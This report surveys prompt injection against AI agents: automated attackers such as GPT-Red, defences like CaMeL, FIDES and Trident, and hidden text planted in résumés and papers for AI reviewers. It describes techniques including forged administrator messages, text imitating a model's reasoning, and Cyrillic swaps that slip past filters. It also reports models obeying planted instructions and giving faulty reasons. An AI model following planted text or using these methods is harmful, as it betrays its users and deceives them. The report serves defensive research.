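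Participants in the competition could see the conversation in which their text would appear, an advantage most real attackers lack. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, which may have weakened them.

By autumn 2026 these attacks had largely stopped working. Fewer than 1% succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, and Wallace and colleagues found that none succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Part of the improvement may come from companies training on what the competition revealed, since the organisers gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models. OpenAI says it did not train GPT-5.6 on the competition's attacks. Either way, resisting last year's attacks doesn't show how well a model would resist new ones.

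### Sixteen attackers working together

Google DeepMind published a harder test in November 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) presents 100 scenarios in which an agent does a job for a user and the last tool result contains the attacker's text. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record particular blood pressure and heart rate readings. An attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted.

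Sixteen AI agents attack each scenario in eight teams of two. Each agent can test 20 texts, for a maximum of 320 tries per scenario. After each try, the agent sees what the defending model did and gets a score with partial credit, which shows when it is getting closer. The agents can also look up the best attempts so far and leave notes for each other. Each team starts with a strategy that the researchers collected by attacking an older Gemini model.

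The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted. All the columns except the last allow 150 tries.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
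| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Small differences between the study's figures mean little, because it gives both 11% and 17% for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash under what appear to be the same conditions.

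Gemini 4 Argon appeared to resist every attack until it faced attackers as capable as itself. Those attackers succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 26%. The difference suggests that the attackers were learning, though with 100 scenarios some of it could be luck.

Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was better than weaker attackers at making the planted action look like a step the user's job required. It also dropped wordings that made the defender suspicious, and moved to promising ideas sooner.

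Another experiment suggests that the main results may understate what a persistent attacker can do. When Argon attacked with the prepared strategies, Gemini 3.8 Flash was still resisting after 150 tries in 34% of scenarios. When Argon started with no strategies but could save what worked and reuse it in later scenarios, that share fell to 5%. A fraud ring that attacks the same loan agent every week would build up this kind of experience. The researchers don't report the same test with Argon as the defender.

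The three models at the bottom of the table, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's model, are open-weight. A bank might choose one to keep its customers' data on its own machines, and would then depend almost entirely on protections outside the model. When the three were used to attack Gemini 4 Argon, the best defender, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each succeeded in about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries, and DeepSeek's model never did. Criminals who rely on free models would therefore struggle against Gemini 4 Argon for now, but open models tend to catch up within months.

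Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to real products. The Gemini models ran without the external defences, such as filters, that Google normally puts around them. The attacker's goals were also harmless actions, chosen to test whether a model follows a stranger's instructions separately from whether it recognises a dangerous request. A model that records a false heart rate might still refuse to send out passwords, so the 34% isn't an estimate of how often thieves would succeed. Still, criminals can sometimes build an attack from steps that look harmless on their own, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

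A smaller test in the same study used AgentDojo's scenarios and left the external defences on. GLM-5.3 successfully attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries, while an openly available attack tool succeeded in 2. Attacks almost always succeeded in the tests shown in the table, but the goals, the attacker and the number of tries were also different, so we can't tell how much the external defences contributed to the lower rate. The study didn't test any OpenAI or Anthropic models as defenders.

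### Training a model against an automated attacker

Developers can use automated attackers to train their models as well as to test them. Google DeepMind (2025) described doing this with Gemini. According to SecurityWeek, one adaptive attack on an email assistant succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a trained attacker that looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent.

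OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, is a much larger version of this idea. OpenAI used about as much computation to train it as for the later training of its recent commercial models. The method is self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders improve by competing:

1. A program picks a task for a defender, such as researching a report, and one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a single search result.
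2. GPT-Red receives a goal, for example to make the defender upload private data. It drafts a text, tests it on the defender, reads what happened and revises.
3. The final text goes into a new run of the task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and still finishes the job.
4. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

The defender has to complete its task because it could otherwise become safe by refusing to do anything. OpenAI uses several defenders because an attacker facing only one tended to settle on a single trick.

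Early in training, GPT-Red mostly wrote commands for the defender model to ignore its instructions. Later it learned to write text that resembled the defender's own reasoning, so that the defender treated GPT-Red's plan as a decision it had already made.

Wallace and colleagues compared attacks on GPT-5.1 by GPT-Red and by people, using scenarios from a 2025 competition. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Practice on the target explains part of the gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

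GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by forging details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. The results vary a great deal from test to test.

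| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the earlier competition | Resisted all |
| GPT-Red's attacks placed in the user's own message | Failed 0.05% of the time |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | Resisted between 50% and 89% of the time |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9% of the time, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

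The fourth row is probably the best guide to unfamiliar attacks, although part of the test was deliberately hard, because OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The third row is not comparable with Google's 66% because OpenAI averaged over attempts. A model that fails to resist 4% of attempts could still fail in most scenarios against an attacker with 320 tries.

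OpenAI says that training against GPT-Red did not reduce GPT-5.6's normal abilities. GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so models trained against it may be weaker there. OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, so that criminals can't use it. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat the tests.

### Whether the problem is going away

The best evidence that the problem is shrinking comes from comparing attackers and defenders of the same generation. In Google's study, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 150 attack attempts by a copy of itself in 17% of scenarios. The figures for its successors were 82%, 73% and 87%. Within this family, defence has improved faster than attack, although most of the gain came in a single step and Argon belongs to a different line of models from the Flash series. Wallace and colleagues expect the process to reinforce itself, because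 each stronger defender gives the next attacker a harder target to practise on, but they also write that robustness "remains far from solved".

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the problem of hidden instructions may never be completely solved, because training a model to prioritise its owner's instructions adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. Blocking known attack phrases doesn't help much, because attackers can always reword them. Damianakis and Psounis describe the field's broad view as "not solvable, only containable". They calculate that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, so testers can never try more than a tiny fraction. A low attack success rate may therefore only mean that nobody has found a text that works yet.

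This argument makes a guarantee unlikely, but it doesn't show how low attackers' success rate can go. Banks already employ staff who have no guaranteed way to spot a forged letter. An attack on a model is easier to reuse, though, because a text that fools it may work at every bank that uses it until the developer retrains it, while a trick that fools one loan officer may not fool the next. In Google's study, 320 tries were enough to beat the best defender in a third of the scenarios, and that many tries would probably cost far less than the value of a £10,000 loan.

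Models also resist less often as attackers get better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios when a copy of itself attacked, but in only 34% when Gemini 4 Argon did. If a bank keeps the same model for a year, its original test results will probably come to overstate the model's resistance. Most of these tests also measure whether a model obeys planted commands, so they are weak evidence of whether it would resist forged facts like those in the vending machine attack.

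David C advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain despite their best efforts, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. He also suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker refining an attack may cause several. His advice implies that a language model may be the wrong tool for handling a bank's loans if the bank couldn't tolerate it occasionally following an attacker's instructions.

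## System designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Even if an attacker has completely fooled the bank's model, the software that carries out its tool calls can still block the payment. The hard part is writing rules that block the attacker's payments without blocking the bank's own.

### CaMeL and a bank transfer

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides an agent's work between two language models and a conventional program called an interpreter. The two-model split follows Simon Willison's 2023 proposal. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the design.

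Suppose an employee types "Pay Hartley's latest invoice". Hartley is a surveying firm in the bank's supplier register.

1. The planning model reads this request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch Hartley's latest invoice, extract the amount, look up Hartley's account in the register, and send the amount to that account.
2. The interpreter runs the program line by line and fetches the invoice.
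3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools, so it can't pay anyone.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before any money moves, the interpreter runs a policy, a few lines of code that check the proposed payment against those records and allow or deny it.

If the invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a different account, they have no effect, because the plan takes the account number from the register. A poorly written plan might take the number from the invoice instead. The attacker's number would then reach the payment step, but it would be recorded as coming from an outsider's document, and the policy would deny the payment.

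The amount is harder to protect. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules blocks any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. That would also block honest invoices, since only the invoice states what Hartley is owed. The bank could make the employee type the amount, or it could accept invoice amounts up to a limit, such as £2,000. With that limit, a forged invoice could still cost the bank £2,000, but the money would go to the real Hartley, which could return it.

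CaMeL checks calls one at a time, so ten payments of £2,000 could all pass. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs, which can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before payment. *Trident* (2026), a newer design, also has policies that keep a count across calls.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

Planted text can't add a tool call to a plan that is already fixed. It can only cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs. Records of the data's origin limit where a wrong answer can go. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of these agents, changes to untrusted data can't influence any value that the program recognises as trusted.

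These guarantees hold even if an attacker fools the quarantined model, but they depend on correct records, policies and code. Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL's normal mode, and 23.1% of their forged-data attacks succeeded. They found a bug that dropped the record of origin whenever the quarantined model extracted a value, and reported it to CaMeL's developers.

Information can also leak through which steps of a plan are carried out. If the plan sends a reminder only when an account is overdrawn, anyone who sees the reminder learns that the account is overdrawn, even if the message contains no private data. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks these indirect influences, but it blocks more legitimate work.

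The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. *Trident* tested CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 42.3% of tasks when there was no attack, against 82.5% for an undefended agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46.4% and 86.6%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL with either model. The added expense would matter less to a business such as a bank, since the average cost of a run rose only from 1.2 to 3.4 cents with GPT-4.1 and from 5.3 to 7.6 cents with Sonnet.

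### Labels for trusted and secret data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that still lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. FIDES uses one label for trust and another for secrecy, and combined data takes the stricter label of each kind.

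| Data | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The loan officer's request | Trusted | Public |
| The credit bureau's file | Trusted | Secret |
| The applicant's letter | Untrusted | Secret |
| A summary of the file and the letter | Untrusted | Secret |

The secrecy label can also list who may read something. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both.

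FIDES then applies two rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. The agent may send data only to people allowed to read all of it. The second rule would stop a hijacked agent from emailing customers' files to a stranger, though it wouldn't stop the hijacking by itself.

These rules would stop an ordinary agent from doing most useful work, because everything it did after reading one outside email would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the next step depends on the contents, the planning model can have a quarantined model read them and choose an answer from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries three,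 which is too little to hold an attacker's instructions. The bank can decide which actions may depend on such answers.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with the rules on. This result slightly overstates the protection FIDES would give in practice, because the researchers labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, while a bank would have to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

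The ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without the rules and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. Many of FIDES's failures were by design, since several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Across all tasks, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1, a better model trained to reason.

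### False answers and forged records

An answer can have the right label and still be false. Suppose the loan agent asks its quarantined model whether the applicant earns more than £40,000, and a forged payslip leads it to answer yes. The bank then makes a bad loan, even though the answer is a single bit and the agent follows the bank's policy exactly. *Trident* acknowledges the same limit in its own system.

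Agent data injection, the forging of trusted records described earlier, exploits this weakness systematically. Choi and colleagues ran their 108 attacks on GPT-5.2 with different defences in place.

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent (a model writes permission rules for each task) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
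| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Planning before reading reduced the attack success rate only to 40.7% because, as *CapLite* (2026) explains, an attacker who can't add a step may still be able to choose the details of a planned one, such as the recipient of an email. When CaMeL's two models were used without its policies, 25.0% of attacks still succeeded because the quarantined model misread the forged records.

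The unpredictable codes add little overhead and work well when an attacker has to imitate a particular field, but they fail when the agent processes a whole list. For example, an agent adding up an applicant's transactions would include a fake one even if it carried the wrong code.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some jobs are impossible to plan in advance. If an employee writes "Sort out whatever the caterer is asking for in that email", the right steps depend on whether the email contains an invoice, a complaint or a change of date, and the planning model doesn't see the email. The model can include steps for several possibilities, an approach that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies to agents that operate a computer screen, but the plan won't cover anything the model failed to predict.

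AgentDojo has few tasks like this. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of its 97 tasks this way, while *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6. Li and colleagues therefore built 60 tasks that require the agent to change its plan partway through and follow at least one helpful instruction it finds, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of them with any model, while an undefended GPT-4o completed 53.3%.

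*Trident*, from November 2026, tries to allow this kind of replanning safely. Like FIDES, it hides untrusted text from the planning model and passes on answers from fixed lists. A third model writes the task's permissions from the user's request before the agent reads anything. These permissions are subordinate to a "root policy", which an administrator writes and neither the agent nor the user can override. If the agent proposes an action that the root policy allows but the task's permissions don't, the system asks the user.

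The researchers tested it on 45 tasks of their own, nearly all of which depend on what the agent reads. The table shows results for runs under attack, and its last two columns assume the user approves every request.

| Design | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
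| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| FIDES, never asks the user | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| FIDES, asks the user | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| *Trident* | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

CaMeL scores low partly because it blocks innocent actions. In 574 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, it denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker. *Trident* did much better, but still completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs on the 18 tasks where the content decided which actions to take. It cost 10 to 24 cents a run, and a more persistent automated attack raised the attack success rate with GPT-4.1 from 4.1% to 10.0%. The researchers chose older models that the attacks could still beat, so these figures are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed against the newest ones.

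*Trident* includes a computer-checked proof that every action passes the root policy. A second proof limits how far an attacker can steer the agent by counting the bits that reach the planning model, but the limit is loose in practice. A typical run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for signals such as whether a call had failed. With 24 bits, an attacker could in theory choose among about 17 million (2²⁴) courses of action. The researchers set the bit budgets too high to affect these results, and credit the hidden text, the policies and the user's review instead.

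### Detectors, permissions and isolation

A detector that scans incoming text for hidden instructions is much easier to add than a new architecture, but it can mistake the instructions in honest documents for attacks. With GPT-4o on Li and colleagues' tasks, a detector from the company ProtectAI cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 0.9%, but the agent then completed no tasks, even without an attack. Meta's PromptGuard 2 interfered less with normal work, but 27.2% of attacks still succeeded. In Choi and colleagues' tests, it caught 326 of 935 hidden instructions and none of the 108 forged records. A detector can remove crude attacks and alert staff to them, but a bank shouldn't rely on one to protect its payments.

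Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. Costa and colleagues tested a simple version, in which the model discards tools it doesn't expect to need, and successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. With the same method, GPT-4o completed only 8.3% of Li and colleagues' tasks, because it had discarded tools it needed later.

Progent avoids this by updating the agent's permissions as results arrive, but an attacker can influence the updates. In *Trident*'s tests, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded when the user approved every update. Limits set by staff are less flexible, but planted text can't change them. The bank could let its loan agent read credit files without editing them, pay only into accounts in the applicant's name, and lend no more than a fixed total each day. These limits also save computing time. Wang and colleagues found that agents with Progent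 or tool filtering ran faster than undefended ones, while some defences that check each step with another model made agents about three times slower.

Isolated execution would stop a hijacked loan agent from reading the payroll database, but not from approving a bad loan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that isolation only works if someone has configured it correctly.

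Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a thief can use them. The evidence for this comes from incidents rather than controlled tests. In the second LiteLLM attack, the leaked master key was five months old when the intruder used it, so a one-day limit would have made it useless. In the attack on Amazon's AgentCore, however, the instructions planted in other agents' memories outlasted the stolen credentials. Short-lived credentials also don't protect against an attacker who hijacks an agent while it is properly logged in.

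### How often people approve the wrong action

Most of these designs send difficult cases to a person, so they depend on that person paying attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with agents that tried to do more than their task required. In one version, participants wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do and when it had to ask. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically, so most of the failures happened when the agent asked for approval. The 148 exclude requests that participants refused, so these figures don't show how often people approve bad requests.

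*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns companies not to mistake repeated approval for trust, because it may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline.

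According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability.

Users find it harder to stay alert when attacks are rare. In *Trident*'s tests, the system sent the user about one request per run, and the user saw the attacker's action in 6.7% of attacked runs. At those rates, if an attacker targeted one run in 1,000, an employee would see about one malicious request in every 15,000, and few people would keep reading carefully over that many requests.

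Good design can limit the harm from careless approval. Even a user who approved everything would have let through at most 4.8% of the standard attacks on *Trident*, partly because the planning model rarely proposed what the attacker wanted. *Trident* also shows the exact account and amount and marks which details came from an outsider. A system can also ask for approval only when an action looks risky. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found in May 2026 that this was the only approach claimed to combine few requests with high security, and that no commercial product used it.

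### The April 2026 guidance

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; NSA, 2026; CISA, 2026), cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly warn that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. In their example, hidden text in a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

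The Australian Signals Directorate summarises the advice as introducing agents gradually, limiting them to low-risk tasks, and using strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. The agencies also suggest considering whether to drop a low-value repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* notes that each agent should have its own identity, which would help a bank trace an action to the agent that took it and cut off only that agent. In July the Australian Signals Directorate added advice on logging agents' actions and having a way to halt them.

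Taken literally, this advice rules out an agent that approves £10,000 loans by itself using documents that applicants supply. A bank could comply by starting with an agent that only collects and checks documents. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want people to approve high-impact actions. The evidence on fatigue suggests keeping approval requests rare, for example by asking staff to confirm payments to new accounts but not routine credit checks.

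## Manipulated inputs in hiring, peer review and medicine

Limiting an agent's tools does little to prevent wrong judgements. A program that ranks job applicants may be unable to send email or move money, but an applicant who raises their score can still take an interview from a better candidate. The applicant doesn't need to break into anything, because the employer asks for the document the program reads.

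### Scores and cut-offs

Many automated decisions come down to comparing a score with a cut-off. If *s*(*x*) is the score that software gives to application *x*, and *t* is the cut-off, the rule is:

accept if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*

A manipulation that adds *d* points changes the result only for people whose honest score is below the cut-off *t* but no lower than *t* − *d*. If the cut-off is 70, an extra 5 points gets someone with 67 through but makes no difference to someone with 50 or 80. Small manipulations therefore matter most when many applicants score just below the cut-off. If the employer has a fixed number of interviews, anyone who gets through this way takes the place of someone else, usually another borderline candidate.

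The score a candidate needs to be shortlisted can vary a great deal between models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight models assess 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs, and compared each model's scores out of 100 with its own yes-or-no decisions. The cut-off that best matched those decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. The same 12.5-point drop would have put a candidate who started at 60 below the model's cut-off.

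Close decisions can also depend on chance. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second.

### Adversarial examples and hidden text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. If *f* is the model, *x* the original input and δ (delta) the change, the attacker looks for a δ that satisfies:

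*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed, usually small enough that people won't notice. For a photograph, the limit might be that each colour value can change by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Such a small change can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has about 150,000 colour values. Suppose changing any one of them by 1 moves a simple model's score by 0.0001 points. An attacker who changes all of them by 2, each in the direction that raises the score, adds 30 points. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by less than 0.1 points. An attacker can find the right directions most easily with a copy of the model's weights.

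Attackers can't change a word by a tiny fraction, so they swap letters or rephrase sentences. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a lethal dose of aspirin, which a safety filter may miss if some of the Latin letters are replaced with Cyrillic ones that look the same.

Hidden text gives the model extra material that a person can't see, whereas an adversarial example makes the model misjudge material that a person can also see. The hidden text can be a large change to the model's input, such as a whole new paragraph, even though the page looks the same. Anyone with a word processor can add it, but it is easier to detect than an adversarial example because software can compare the text in the file with what appears on the page. This check doesn't detect careful rewording of the visible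 text.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for hidden text in 196,682 real résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The rest came from other companies' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

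The researchers built two detectors. The first uses fixed rules to find text that a person couldn't see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the background. A language model then classifies only the suspicious passages as attempted manipulation or formatting accidents. The second detector uses an image-reading model to compare a picture of every page with the text that software extracts from the file, and to find any text that doesn't appear in the picture.

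Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand.

| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the second flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

About 86% of the first detector's flags were right, compared with 93% for the second. But the second cost 134 times as much to run, so the researchers used the first for the full count. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

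Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, which slightly overstates the case. If 14% of the flags were wrong, the share of résumés correctly flagged was closer to 0.9%. But finding no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés doesn't rule out that both detectors missed it in up to 3% of all unflagged résumés.

The share of résumés with hidden text rose in 2024 and then fell. In the applicant-tracking systems it was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product it fell similarly, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to around 1.0% in late 2025. The paper's abstract mentions only an increase. The number of manipulated résumés in the matching product did keep growing, because more people applied. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the peak and that fear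 of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation.

Very few applicants hid orders to the AI. In over 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was only keywords or claims, most often lists of skills. Some applicants had copied the requirements from the job advertisement. People were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, because older software also searched for them. Hidden keywords may also work better than orders. Many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and a hidden skill can end up in the skills field, but there is no field for an order to hire the candidate.

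General prompt-injection detectors are a poor choice for employers. On a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated, PromptGuard found 5 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged nearly every résumé.

The study did not measure whether hidden text helped anyone get a job. The résumés came without hiring outcomes, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems. They also couldn't tell how many of the hidden claims were false.

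### When added text improves a candidate's rank

An experiment published in June 2026 fills part of this gap. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten synthetic candidates for an IT support job. The researchers added either a sentence praising a candidate or an instruction to rank that candidate first. Neither addition included any new qualifications.

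In one version, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In the other, half had ten years and half had five. The table shows the average number of places gained when only one candidate had the added text.

| Model and added text | Gain among equal candidates | Gain for a less experienced candidate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, order | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, praise | 0.6 | 0.0 |
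| GPT-4o-mini, order | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Among equal candidates, the average starting place is 5.5, so the average gain can be at most 4.5 places. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore put the candidate with the added text at or near the top almost every time.

Baxi and colleagues write that added text can "occasionally" lift weaker candidates above stronger ones. Their results for DeepSeek-V3.2 are worse than "occasionally" implies. If the model ranked perfectly, the five less experienced candidates would start in places 6 to 10, an average of 8. A gain of 6.5 places would raise that average to 1.5, ahead of nearly all the more experienced candidates. If they started higher, they would finish higher still.

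The gain shrank as more candidates added the text. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, the gain fell towards zero once about eight of the ten had added the text, because they were competing with each other for the same top places.

Honest candidates may still lose out at that point. The ten candidates are ranked against each other, so when one moves up, the others must drop by the same number of places in total. When a single candidate gains 4.2 places, the other nine lose about half a place each. If eight candidates gained a quarter of a place on average, the two honest ones would lose a full place each. The experiment's results do not include these losses.

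About one in a hundred real résumés contains hidden text, and the technique helps an applicant most when it is this rare. But the experiment covered only one job and a pool of ten applicants, and it didn't test hidden keywords, the method used by most real applicants who hide text.

More recent models can also follow instructions planted in résumés. Roy and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested often did so when there was no protection. A warning to treat the résumé as evidence, not instructions, stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the planted instructions much less often when the warning was combined with a marker inserted between the résumé's words, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed them. Employers therefore need to test the particular model they use.

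The model's explanation may not reveal the manipulation. In tests that included instructions placed in résumés and improper requests from staff, 93 attempts reversed the model's decision, and its stated reasons became faulty in all 93. In one example, the model changed its finding on a missing qualification from "not met" to "met", which a recruiter would notice only by checking the résumé.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

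Scientists have tried the same trick on peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot. Zhicheng Lin's commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* describes 18 manuscripts on a preprint server that were found in July 2025 to contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as an order to give only positive reviews. One author planned to withdraw their paper, while another defended the hidden text as a test of whether reviewers were obeying the rules.

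The defence that hidden text was only meant to catch reviewers using AI is weak when the text asks for praise, because a hidden request to include an unusual word would reveal the AI without changing its verdict. *AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process* reports that several authors withdrew their papers, some apologised and several institutions opened investigations. Conferences had already accepted some of the papers.

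Organisers have since tightened their rules. The ICLR conference's 2026 policy classed hidden instructions as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists South Korean guidelines that ban them.

In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that contained a hidden instruction the journal's checks had missed. The publisher found a breach of its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors confirmed adding the instruction to a revised version, in white one-point type within the data availability statement.

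Such text is easy to find once somebody looks. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found an instruction in a figure in another preprint by searching the file for the word "ignore". Courts have the same problem. In August 2026 Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden prompts in court filings and hid more after being caught.

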